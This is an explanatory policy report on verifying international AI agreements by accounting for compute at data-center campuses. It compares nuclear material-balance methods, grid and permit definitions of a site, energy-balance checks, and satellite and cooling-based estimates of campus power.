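# Grid connections and gigawatt campuses as units for accounting for AI compute

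## What is an accounting boundary, and why draw one at the grid connection?

Training and running large AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips, most of which are in data centers, buildings that house servers and supply them with power and cooling. Governments that wanted to limit AI computing, or just measure it, could make an agreement about those chips. To account for them, each party would report what it has and what it does with it (a declaration), and an outside party (the verifier) would check the report. Both would first have to agree on what one report covers, which could be a chip, a building, a company or a whole country.

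An accounting boundary is the line around one account. The parties measure and report what crosses the line, but not what moves inside it. One candidate is the edge of a large data center campus, which is one or more data center buildings close together that share a site operator, a hardware owner or a power supply. A campus takes in electricity at only a few places, and the biggest campuses take in as much as a city, which is why the grid connection has been suggested as the place to draw the line. The approach borrows from nuclear safeguards, where inspectors have kept accounts of this kind since the 1970s.

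### How nuclear inspectors keep the books

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful use into weapons. The inspection agreements follow the IAEA's 1972 model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153). Inspectors cannot follow every gram around a plant, so the agency divides the plant into material balance areas.

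The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines a material balance area as one where it is possible to determine the quantity of nuclear material in every transfer in or out, and the quantity inside whenever the rules call for a count. These measurements take place at key measurement points, which are locations such as inputs, outputs and stores where the material is in a measurable form.

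The bookkeeping itself is simple. Take the opening stock (PB), add the receipts and other increases (X), subtract the shipments and other decreases (Y), and the result is the book inventory, the amount that ought to be there. Then count what is there, the closing stock (PE). The difference has the name "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Suppose a uranium fuel plant starts the year with 1,000 kg, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg, so its book inventory is 1,020 kg. At the end of the year the staff stop work, weigh everything and find 1,017 kg, so 3 kg are unaccounted for.

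Whether 3 kg is alarming depends on how accurately the plant measures its material. The IAEA expects a uranium fuel fabrication plant in normal operation to close its balance with a relative standard deviation of 0.3 percent, and a plutonium reprocessing plant 1 percent. On roughly a tonne of uranium, 0.3 percent is about 3 kg, so measurement error alone could explain the gap. A gap of 30 kg would need another explanation. Where the material comes as intact, countable items, like the fuel assemblies at most reactors, MUF should be zero, and any other value is a reason to investigate.

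Nobody has to watch the uranium move between machines inside a material balance area, which is much of the method's appeal. Under INFCIRC/153, a state can even request a special area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. But the absolute error grows with the amount of material, so the same 0.3 percent measurement uncertainty that comes to 3 kg on a tonne comes to 300 kg on a hundred tonnes. The IAEA therefore has to relate the size of an area to the accuracy it can reach. It also reports by area, giving the state a statement of its conclusions for each one after inspectors have verified the count and calculated the balance.

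### From the transmission line to the chip

The equipment that carries power to a campus's chips forms a chain that can be treated the same way. Power arrives on a high-voltage transmission line, and a substation lowers the voltage to a level the campus can distribute. The utility's meter sits at the point of interconnection, where the customer's equipment joins the grid, usually at or next to the substation. Cables run from there to the buildings, where more equipment lowers the voltage again and feeds the servers. Inside each server, a power supply feeds the chips. Some campuses also have on-site generation, meaning power plants that feed the campus directly and whose output doesn't pass through the utility's meter.

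How much power a campus uses depends on where along this chain one measures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, sorts the consumption into nested levels. The innermost level covers only the AI chips. The next covers whole servers, including their ordinary processors, storage and internal connections. The third covers all IT equipment, including the switches between servers, and the power that reaches this equipment is called IT power. The outermost level adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses to give facility power, which is everything the campus draws.

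Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is a facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. The 96 AI data centers in a tally by Epoch AI have a combined facility capacity of 19.6 gigawatts and a combined IT capacity of 15.1 gigawatts, for an overall peak PUE of 1.3. Epoch AI puts the overhead at 20 to 50 percent of IT capacity. So a verifier who knows only that a campus can draw one gigawatt can infer that its IT capacity is probably between 670 and 830 megawatts.

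A gigawatt is a billion watts. An average American household uses a little over 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 1.2 kilowatts, so a continuous gigawatt would supply roughly 800,000 households. Epoch AI compares a site of more than a gigawatt with San Diego, and one of 50 megawatts with Albany, New York. These site figures are capacities, and average draw is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

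At the far end of the chain, the unit changes from watts to computing performance. Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one H100, an Nvidia chip now commonly used for comparison. The leading data centers of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI projected that the largest one in 2026 would have 1.4 million.

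The definition leaves the numerical precision open, and a treaty would have to fix it, because chips run faster when they work with less precise numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses 16-bit numbers, at which an H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations, at which an H100 is twice as fast. An H100 counts as one H100-equivalent on either scale, but a chip that matches it at 16 bits and runs no faster at 8 bits would count as one under the draft treaty and as half of one in Epoch AI's database.

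### The case for the meter, and the basic objection

The first argument for drawing the boundary at the grid connection is that a gigawatt substation, unlike a rack of AI servers, is too big to fit in a truck. Its transformers are large and built to order. The utility has to study whether its lines can carry the load, and local authorities have to issue permits. Much of this work produces records before the first server arrives. Epoch AI already uses satellite images, permits and company disclosures to estimate the IT power and computing capacity of individual sites. Scher and colleagues expect data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents to be hard to hide because of their physical footprint and power draw, and think intelligence services could probably locate ones of about 10,000.

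The second argument is that energy is conserved. Apart from what is stored in batteries or flows back to the grid, every megawatt-hour that enters a campus is used there and ends up as heat. Suppose the meters at the boundary record 600,000 megawatt-hours in a 30-day month, and the operator declares 400,000 for the IT equipment and 120,000 for cooling and losses. That leaves 80,000 megawatt-hours, an average of 111 megawatts. Utility meters are accurate to well under one percent, so metering error cannot explain the gap, and something on the site is using that power. The nuclear balance works the same way, except that it also includes stocks. A campus stores almost no electricity, so the verifier has no stock to count at the end of the month and needs an itemised list of uses to compare with the outer meter's total.

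Metering at the boundary is also cheap. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note that a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data center, whereas precise readings for each chip may require redesigning the server to put a sensor between every chip and its power supply. They add that inspectors may have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. If the boundary leaves out on-site generation, the metered energy will not match the energy used inside it.

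An agreement about AI, however, would cover computation, which does not obey a conservation law. Uranium, the material a nuclear treaty covers, arrives at the fuel plant from outside, whereas chips perform computation on the campus and leave no stock of it to measure afterwards. How much they perform per megawatt-hour depends on the type of chip, how well the software uses the chips and how busy they are. In the example above, even if the operator fully accounted for the missing 80,000 megawatt-hours, the verifier would still not know whether the other 400,000 went into training a prohibited model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather.

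Nuclear accounting also uses energy to estimate a quantity that nobody has measured directly. A reactor makes plutonium out of uranium, and no meter records the plutonium as it forms. Operators calculate the amount from the reactor's power records, and the IAEA lists the "relationship between plutonium produced and power generated" among the data that can support an accounting entry. But reactor physics constrains the ratio of plutonium to energy, and the plutonium stays in the fuel, where inspectors can go back to it. By contrast, the ratio of computation to energy changes with every new generation of chips, and a trained model is a file; you can't tell from its size how many operations went into it.

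For an AI agreement, an energy account is a proxy for computing. It can still set an upper limit on how many chips are running, because chips need power. How tight that limit is depends on the conversion from megawatts to chips. Baker and colleagues considered accounting for electrical power but decided against it, arguing that electricity has so many other uses that accounting for AI computing directly would be less intrusive.

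### Who has proposed accounts for data centers

Four detailed proposals from 2024 and 2025 deal with data centers in international AI agreements. They count chips, or what chips do, and cover data centers because the chips are there. None uses the grid connection as its unit of account. No international agreement in force appears to account for AI computing in any unit.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose following chips through their supply chain, so that verification would not depend on finding secret data centers. Inspectors would also visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras so that declared chips stay put. Scher and Thiergart favor tracking chips because developers are learning to train one model across many sites, covert data centers may be hard to detect, and the supply chain for AI chips is narrow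 enough to monitor.

They also describe "compute accounting", which is closer to a nuclear balance than an electricity meter is. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier tests the entries, and the operator then has to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. A thousand chips can supply at most 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, so if the verifier can confirm 700,000 of them, at most 20,000 are available for anything else. Baker and colleagues use the same logic for uses that occupy thousands of chips for several months. Organisations would declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for, and power meters would be one kind of sensor helping to estimate the total that the declared uses should add up to.

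The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues most resembles nuclear safeguards. Any set of connected or co-located chips above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility. Each party would submit a register of these clusters, listing the type, number and location of the chips, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. This is equivalent to an item-counting material balance area, with chips in place of fuel assemblies, where the physical count should match the register exactly. The grid connection could not serve as the boundary for this count. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, draw something like 20 kilowatts with their servers, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation in load at any substation.

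*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to accounting by campus. Harack and colleagues note that many proposals, and much of their own work, treat the data center as the main unit to govern and verify. They also discuss smaller units: single chips, "pods" of dozens to hundreds of chips that work together, and data centers in shipping containers. They define the unit by a secure enclosure around the hardware and its data connections, and use electricity separately, to look for undeclared data centers. Site-level power readings reveal very little about the computing inside, they write, but a verifier could compare a country's power infrastructure with its list of declared data centers. Even that would take some negotiating, since a detailed map of a national grid has strategic value and states may not want to share one.

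## How would the boundary of a campus be drawn?

To account for a campus by its electricity, a verifier first has to decide which buildings, cables and power plants belong to it. Several groups have already had to define "one site". Grid operators need a definition to decide which customers require a special study, air pollution regulators to decide who needs a permit, researchers to avoid counting the same data center twice, and people drafting a treaty on AI chips to decide which chips count together. Their definitions differ, as an invented example shows.

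### One layout, four answers

Company A owns Building 1, which draws up to 200 megawatts, and Building 3, which draws up to 60. Company B owns Building 2, which stands beside Building 1 and draws up to 100. Buildings 1 and 2 get grid power through the east substation, behind a single utility meter. Building 3 is three kilometers away and is the only building served by the west substation. Across a public road from Building 1, Company A runs a 150-megawatt gas plant, which feeds Building 1 through a private cable and sends any surplus to the grid through the east substation. One AI developer rents Buildings 2 and 3 and connects them with a fast fiber link.

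| Definition of one site | Resulting accounts | Errors it invites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electrical: behind a shared grid connection | Buildings 1 and 2 with the gas plant; Building 3 | Merges two unrelated owners |
| Environmental: adjacent and under common control | Building 1 with the gas plant; Building 2; Building 3 | Splits buildings that share a meter; loses the plant if another company controls it |
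| Geographic: same owner or operator, usually within 10 km | Buildings 1 and 3; Building 2 | Leaves out the gas plant unless someone adds it |
| Networked: joined by fast links | Buildings 2 and 3; Building 1 | Leaves out the gas plant; changes whenever someone adds or cuts a link |

Each possible pair of buildings ends up together under exactly one of the four definitions.

### The grid rules

Large loads concern grid operators because they can disturb everyone else's supply. On July 22, 2026, data centers on the utility Dominion's system cut their demand by roughly 3.8 gigawatts after a routine fault there (Meier, 2026, *NERC Computational Load Update*). Rules written with such events in mind sort customers by size and by where they connect, with little regard to who is computing what.

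The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid in most of that state. Its *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) defines a large load as one or more facilities at a single site, "behind one or more common points of interconnection or service delivery points", with a combined peak demand of at least 75 megawatts. Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, uses a similar unit. It calls for connection standards wherever "the total load at a single site" would exceed a threshold. *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*, a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner, puts that threshold at 75 megawatts.

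The federal rules are not yet settled. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, told six regional grid operators to defend or change their rules on large loads. One was PJM, whose grid stretches from New Jersey to Illinois. FERC's order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site behind one or more points of interconnection, with a peak of 50 megawatts or more and a connection above 69 kilovolts. The definition would exclude customers in a co-location arrangement with a power plant. The major grid operators filed their own proposals on November 16 (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

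The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, has a definition specific to computing. In the August 2026 draft, as given by Meier, a "computational load site" is one or more buildings, structures or installations that mainly contain information technology and draw power from the bulk grid. This includes sites for AI, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary cloud services. Registration would start at 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts, "from one or more points of connection", up from 20 megawatts and 60 kilovolts in an April draft, according to a comparison by Texas RE, the regional reliability body for Texas. The related standards passed their final industry ballot in October with the same two thresholds, but still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto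 miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted a proposal to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in November (Patel 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

These rules give different results even for the invented layout. Under ERCOT's wording, Buildings 1 and 2 are facilities behind a common connection, so they count as one 300-megawatt load regardless of who owns them. FERC's wording defines a load by customer, and Companies A and B are two customers, so the two buildings would probably count as two loads. Building 3, at 60 megawatts, is large enough to count under FERC's and NERC's rules but not under ERCOT's.

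All of these wordings rely on the word "site", and none gives a distance. The phrase "one or more" prevents a company from halving its load on paper by adding a second substation. But someone would still have to decide whether Building 3, three kilometers down the road, is on the same site as Building 1. FERC's order treats a load as "electrically proximate" to a power plant if their combined effect on the grid is much the same as if both were at one substation, and gives the example of a load no more than two substations away. An agreement could measure electrical closeness in this way, though engineers would have to study each case.

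An AI agreement would need a broader definition than FERC's. The word "new" excludes every campus that already exists. The last condition excludes any load that connects on a power plant's side of the point of interconnection, because FERC is dealing with those loads in a separate PJM case. That exclusion makes sense for FERC, but in an AI agreement it would leave out many of the campuses that have their own power plants.

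Any threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. ERCOT requires a new study when a customer raises a site's peak demand by 75 megawatts or more, so as the rule is worded, a 300-megawatt campus could add 70 megawatts at the same connection without one. Utilities have faced a related problem when customers spread their demand over several sites. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) lists "aggregated demand clauses for companies and affiliates with multiple facilities" among the available protections. An agreement would need a similar clause and a rule for adding up expansions over time.

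### Air permits, ownership and fiber

Air pollution regulators have dealt with splitting for decades. Under the US Clean Air Act, a new plant needs a stricter permit once its emissions pass a threshold, often 100 or 250 tons a year depending on the type of plant, so a company has an incentive to present one large source as two small ones. The federal permit rules therefore count emitting activities together if they are on contiguous or adjacent properties, are under common control, and belong to the same industrial group.

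Sites separated only by a public road normally still count as adjacent, so the gas plant in the example is adjacent to Building 1. Sites that are far apart may not count as adjacent, even if they depend on each other. In *Summit Petroleum v. EPA* (2012), a federal appeals court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's attempt to treat a gas processing plant and wells spread over about 43 square miles as a single source. The agency had argued that the plant and wells worked as one operation, but the court held that "adjacent" refers to physical distance. By that reasoning, Building 3 is probably a separate source.

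The other two conditions are harder to apply to a power plant. The standard industrial codes put data centers and electricity generation in different groups, so the gas plant counts as part of the same source as Building 1 only if regulators treat it as a support facility, one that exists mainly to serve another. Since 2018 the agency has based common control on who has the power to make the decisions that affect compliance with air rules. If Company A sold the gas plant to an independent power company that made those decisions, the plant could become a separate source even if it still sent all its electricity to Building 1 through the same cable.

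Air law also starts from sources of pollution, and chips emit none. A data center with no gas turbines or diesel generators has almost nothing to put in a permit, however much computing it does. The environmental definition is therefore useful for identifying which power plants belong to a campus, but not for identifying the campus itself.

Outside researchers need a definition that they can apply to photographs and company announcements. Epoch AI's *Frontier Data Centers* (2025) uses one database entry for buildings that share an owner or operator and are usually less than 10 kilometers apart. The ownership condition is needed because a circle of that size in northern Virginia contains dozens of unrelated data centers. It is also the definition's weak point, because developers often hold property through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names. In the example, an analyst who did not recognise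 the company on Building 3's deed would open a second account for it. The word "usually" leaves room for judgement, which is sensible in a research database but would cause disputes under a treaty.

Scher and colleagues draw the boundary around connected chips. Their draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22, so they need to know which chips could work on the same run. In the example, their rule puts Buildings 2 and 3 in one cluster because of the fiber link, even though the buildings have different owners and substations. Of the four definitions, this one comes closest to what the parties to an AI agreement would want to limit.

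However, a network makes a poor boundary for an energy account. No single power meter covers both Buildings 2 and 3, and the developer could connect or disconnect them in an afternoon without changing anything at either substation. The boundary also depends heavily on how fast a link must be to count. Nearly every data center is on the internet, so a low speed threshold would merge whole countries into one cluster, while a high one would let developers split a cluster by using slightly slower links.

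Combining the definitions doesn't solve the problem. The general definition already combines several of them, since any one shared feature is enough to put buildings on the same campus. Buildings 1 and 2 share a power supply and Buildings 1 and 3 share an owner, so all three become one campus. Along a road lined with data centers, links like these could extend the campus to a whole district. A definition this broad is fine for describing the industry, but accounting for compute requires a rule for where a campus ends.

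The electrical definition is the best starting point for an account of energy, mainly because it needs the fewest meters. The utility already meters the east substation, so the verifier only has to add meters for the gas plant and any batteries. An account for Company A alone would need readings from the west substation, the gas plant, and the cable that supplies Building 1 from the shared substation. The meter on that cable would sit on private equipment between two companies, and neither the utility nor the state would normally read it. Any boundary can work with enough meters. The account can list owners, operators and fiber links separately, so that the verifier can still regroup the buildings by company or cluster.

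### Closing the energy balance

Once the boundary is drawn, one equation ties the meters together:

energy used = grid imports + on-site generation − exports − increase in stored energy

Suppose the eastern account, which contains Buildings 1 and 2 and the gas plant, also includes a battery. In a 30-day month, the campus imports 70,000 megawatt-hours from the grid and the gas plant generates 90,000. During maintenance, the buildings need less than the plant produces, so the campus exports 10,000 megawatt-hours to the grid. The battery holds 200 megawatt-hours more at the end of the month than at the start.

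70,000 + 90,000 − 10,000 − 200 = 149,800 megawatt-hours

Over 720 hours that is an average of 208 megawatts, or 69 percent of the 300 megawatts the two buildings can draw. The terms are of very different sizes, and so are the errors from leaving one out:

| Term left out | Calculated use (MWh) | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 149,800 | 0 |
| On-site generation | 59,800 | −60% |
| Grid imports | 79,800 | −47% |
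| Exports | 159,800 | +7% |
| Change in stored energy | 150,000 | +0.1% |

Leaving out the gas plant makes the campus appear to use 83 megawatts on average instead of 208. The missing 125 megawatts is more than Building 2 can draw at full load. The battery has little effect on a monthly average, though it would affect an hourly one.

The largest of these mistakes can happen without any falsified data. According to a presentation by Moorty, a load next to a power plant in Texas typically has a single meter at the point of interconnection and pays for energy only when the combined site is a net consumer. Settlement works in 15-minute intervals. A verifier who added up the net figures for this campus would get 60,000 megawatt-hours, which is correct for billing but 60 percent below actual use. The account needs separate figures for the plant's output, the site's imports and its exports.

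The position of each meter also affects the result slightly. A large transformer loses about half a percent of the energy passing through it, so moving the grid meter from one side to the other would shift this month's result by about 400 megawatt-hours, twice the battery's contribution. A gas plant also uses some of its own output to run pumps and fans. The parties can account for both by agreeing in advance on where to measure.

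Reported supply and use can balance even when the list of meters is incomplete. If Company A failed to declare the gas plant but reported the buildings' consumption honestly, use would exceed supply by 90,000 megawatt-hours, and the verifier would notice. But a company with something to hide would leave out both the plant and the computer hall it feeds, and the remaining figures would still agree. The verifier therefore needs other evidence that no cable crosses the boundary unmetered.

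### What the operator would have to declare

That evidence would come from a declaration with four parts. The first is a one-line diagram, a standard engineering drawing that shows every power source, transformer, breaker, meter and large load, with a single line for each three-phase circuit. For the eastern account, it would show the grid lines into the east substation, the branches to Buildings 1 and 2, the cable under the road, the battery and the backup generators. It would also have to show connections that are normally open, such as a cable between Building 1 and Building 3 that is usually switched off, because closing the switch would move power from one account to the other.

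The next step is to list the meters and feeds, giving each one's location, what lies on either side of it, its accuracy, how often it records and who reads it. Backup generators belong on the list even if they run for only a few hours a year. A House committee version of Senate Bill 6 in the Texas Legislature would have made large customers disclose backup generation that cannot export to the grid and can serve at least half of on-site demand. That cutoff suits emergency planning, but an AI account would also need to include smaller units, because several of them together could power a hidden data hall.

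The site plan maps the same equipment along with buildings, fences, property lines, cable routes and gas pipes. It would name the owner and operator of each building, which would reveal whether two companies are behind one meter. The committee's bill also required customers to prove their right to the land through ownership, a lease or another legal interest, so developers and utilities already exchange such documents. Inspectors could compare the plan with satellite images before they arrive, then walk the fence with the plan and the diagram and look for a cable that appears on neither.

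The last part is notice of changes, much of which existing grid rules cover. ERCOT asks for a commissioning plan that gives the steps by which a new load will reach its peak, and when. It also requires notice of material changes to a project, such as a new point of interconnection, a much faster schedule, different control systems or a different type of load (for example, a data center that becomes a hydrogen plant). ERCOT's examples do not include one AI company replacing another in the same building.

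NERC's draft goes further in some respects. According to Meier, owners would supply information for grid models, including how much of the load is information technology and its "expected use(s) or behavior(s)". They would update this information at least every 13 months, after construction if the finished site differs from the plans, and after any change the regional planner has defined as significant. The draft also requires recorders on the high-voltage side of the main transformer and on circuit breakers, including those for on-site generation where applicable. The recorders are for reconstructing faults, but a verifier could also use them to find out when someone closed the switch toward Building 3.

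Thirteen months is slow for an agreement on AI. According to comments in FERC's record, some large loads take one to two years to build, and transmission owners in PJM told the commission that many data centers start well below their eventual demand and grow into it. An operator that reported only once a year could add a building and fill it between two reports. Operators would therefore have to give notice before energising a new feed, generator or building, and the annual update would serve as a check that nothing was missed.

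### The nuclear precedent

In nuclear inspections, the equivalent document is called "design information". Under the IAEA's model agreement of 1972, a state describes each facility's purpose, capacity and location, the general layout of its important equipment, the form and flow of nuclear material through it, and the procedures for measuring that material. The agency uses the description to choose the material balance areas and measurement points, and it can send inspectors to compare the description with the facility. Because the agency has a say in where the boundary runs, an operator cannot just choose the one that hides the most.

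Under the model agreement, a state can also ask inspectors to study especially sensitive design information on its own premises, so that the documents never leave the country. Electrical diagrams are also sensitive, because they would help anyone planning to sabotage a campus or the grid around it. ERCOT already asks customers to leave its project meetings while staff discuss confidential information about critical infrastructure. A verifier might have to read the one-line diagram at the substation and take away only a list of meters.

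Timing caused the worst trouble. The IAEA's original rule, from the 1970s, let states submit design information as late as 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In the 1990s the agency changed the deadline to when a state decides to build. Iran accepted the change in 2003, announced in 2007 that it was going back to the old rule, and in 2009 disclosed an enrichment plant already under construction near Qom. Iran argued that it had not been required to declare the plant sooner, and the IAEA replied that a state could not drop the newer rule on its own. For a campus, the equivalent of the newer deadline would be when the developer asks for grid power or orders its own generators, well before there are any chips to count.

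## What can outsiders learn from images, permits and power records?

A verifier needs evidence to compare with an operator's declaration. Researchers, journalists and campaigners already study large campuses without the operators' help, mostly from satellite images, permits and utilities' paperwork. Permit applications and requests for grid power usually come first, when the site may still be a field. Images become useful once someone clears the land. After the servers start running, the utility's meter readings are the best record, but outsiders almost never see them.

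### What is visible from above

Analysts usually need a lead from another source to find a data center in satellite images. Epoch AI typically hears of one through the news, a company announcement or another database, then looks for it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how, after news reports of new Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and found large buildings there that matched a known Amazon data center in Indiana. This approach misses sites that nobody has written about, which helps explain why Epoch AI's database covers, by its estimate, less than half of the world's AI computing capacity.

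From above, data halls and warehouses both look like big boxes with pale roofs. Epoch AI tells them apart by looking for three features together. AI servers give off so much heat that most data halls have cooling equipment outside, on the roof or along the walls, which appears as rectangular units with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows beside the building. The third feature is a nearby substation, which in the United States is typically an open gray slab covered with transformers and cables. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that warehouses have trucks and loading areas around the edges, where data centers have machinery. It also warns that a substation next to a data hall may serve someone else. This matters for drawing an accounting boundary because photographs rarely show where the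 underground cables go.

How much an analyst can make out depends on the resolution:

| Type of image | Detail | What it is good for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentinel-2 satellite (free) | 10 m per pixel | Dating land clearing and new buildings |
| Commercial satellite | 50 cm per pixel | Identifying substations, generators and cooling towers |
| Sharpest satellite and aerial images | 30 cm per pixel or less | Counting the small fans on air-cooled chillers |
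| Thermal satellite | 3.5 m per pixel | Possibly detecting heat from roofs, chillers and substations |
| Drone, ordinary or thermal camera | Varies with height | Identifying equipment; judging whether it is running |

Free images are frequent and up to date. Recent sharp images cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each, and clouds can spoil them.

Satellite images are most useful during construction. In October 2024 the developer Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows disturbed earth inside a new perimeter. On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 shows that the foundations were unfinished, and the Federation of American Scientists judges that the steel was only nearing completion in August, though it allows that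 Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company first promised to open in the third quarter of 2025 and later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026. A verifier could have seen from a few free images that the first date was unrealistic.

Pictures taken before the roof goes on can also show how the rows of server racks will be laid out. Once the roof is on, the outside of a data center changes little. Cars in the parking lot show that staff are there, but not what the servers are doing. Heat would be better evidence, and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal pictures from drones to work out when a site started operating. But a drone has to get close, and a government that wanted to keep verifiers out could forbid the flight. SatVu launched a thermal satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026. The Federation of American Scientists expects it to pick up useful signs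 of heat from buildings and equipment, but presents this as a subject for future research.

### From fans to megawatts

A campus's electricity ends up as heat, so the size of its cooling system limits how many servers can run. Epoch AI uses this to estimate a campus's power from its cooling fans.

An analyst first identifies the type of cooling equipment, then counts the units and the fans on each, and measures the fans' diameter and the floor space that a unit takes up. Epoch AI has compared these features with manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts how much heat a unit can remove. Air-cooled chillers and cooling towers each have their own version. The remaining steps are arithmetic:

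IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies, which makes cooling capacity somewhat larger than IT power. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 at companies such as Google and Amazon, which run very large and efficient data centers, and 1.4 elsewhere.

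One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 per tower. If the cooling overhead is 1.1, as assumed here, the building has 191 megawatts of IT power and 230 of facility power. A permit document lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts of cooling, within 1 percent of the estimate from the photograph.

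Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and calls its estimates for those near-perfect. In other cases it has a reference value for comparison, such as an estimate of IT power based on a known number of chips, and its model's results fall between 77 and 118 percent of that value. This range probably understates the model's error, because the largest error was bigger before Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data, and some of the reference values are themselves estimates. A safer guide is a further analysis, which suggests that 80 percent of Epoch AI's IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If Epoch AI puts a campus at 100 megawatts, there is therefore about an 80 percent chance that the real figure is between 71 and 140. This method alone would be unlikely to expose an operator who declared 100 megawatts and had 130.

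According to the specifications, a cooling unit's capacity can be as much as twice or half what the model predicts, depending on operating conditions, though Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. The model also always estimates capacity rather than actual use. The Federation of American Scientists points out that analysts can't determine how fast the fans they count are turning.

The worst mistake so far came from misidentifying cooling equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and their model returned 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the error because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. A similar mistake that gave a believable number could easily have gone into the database.

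Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, and the model does not cover them. One of these buildings can still hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. The design is common enough that a verifier could not treat a roof without fans as proof that a building holds no AI chips. Most large sites do have massive chillers that are hard to hide, as Epoch AI argued when it launched the database in 2025. Epoch AI also expects Amazon's design to become less practical as servers use more power in the same space.

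A second source is the best protection against such errors. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates to compare, some based on cooling and others on reported chips or power.

### What permits disclose

Developers in the United States have to file for permits before they build, and many local governments put the documents online. Air permits are usually the most informative. Data centers normally need one for their diesel generators, and the permit lists how many there are and the capacity of each. Many operators install enough backup to run the whole site, so adding up the generator capacities gives a rough estimate of facility power. But the largest AI campuses increasingly have much less backup, so the sum would underestimate their power. Applications often also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings, the address and the owner's name.

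Building and water permits add detail about the halls and the cooling. Tax agreements can help too. Epoch AI used one for Goodnight, a campus the developer Crusoe is building in Texas. Texas law requires a tax abatement agreement to list the kind, number and location of the planned improvements and to let local officials inspect them. County staff may therefore have a right of entry that international inspectors would have to negotiate for.

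A permit describes a plan, but the developer may build later than planned, or build something smaller, larger or different. For example, Microsoft paused work on the second phase at Fairwater in January 2025, which an outsider could see in satellite images but not in the original permits. Developers can also install equipment before they have a permit for it, as aerial photographs of xAI's gas turbines in Memphis showed.

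A fast-track permit may also escape notice until construction has begun. Floodlight's *Planned Texas data centers could emit more greenhouse gases than many countries* (2026) reports that in 2024 the developers of Stargate Abilene got permission for 10 gas turbines and 62 diesel generators through "permits by rule" and "standard permits". Texas created these for small, common sources of pollution, and they require no public notice or comment period. At least 38 data centers in the state have received such permits since 2024, covering more than 2,100 diesel generators. Floodlight's reporters later read the permits, so a verifier could have found them too, but only by checking the state's files regularly.

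The emissions estimates in these permits cluster just under the legal limits. The estimate for a data center in Whitney was 249.1 tons of nitrogen oxides a year from its generators, where 250 would have triggered a stricter review. The estimate for one near San Antonio was 99.8 tons, against a limit of 100. More than half of the data centers Floodlight identified were similarly close to a limit. An emissions estimate depends partly on how many hours the operator plans to run each generator, so it is a poor guide to the size of the site.

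The first permit was a very poor guide to a campus's final size, because several developers later sought permission for more equipment. The San Antonio operator started with permits for 22 generators and now wants more than 80. The Abilene developers applied for a major permit the year after the minor one, to add 41 turbines and 18 generators. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the Environmental Protection Agency, told Floodlight that all of the Abilene equipment belonged in a single permit.

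The Abilene permits also show that permitted use can differ greatly from actual use. They allow the first 10 turbines to run continuously, but Crusoe told Floodlight that it will use them only for backup. From the permits alone, an outsider couldn't tell whether the plant was supplying its full 360 megawatts all year or almost nothing.

### What power records disclose

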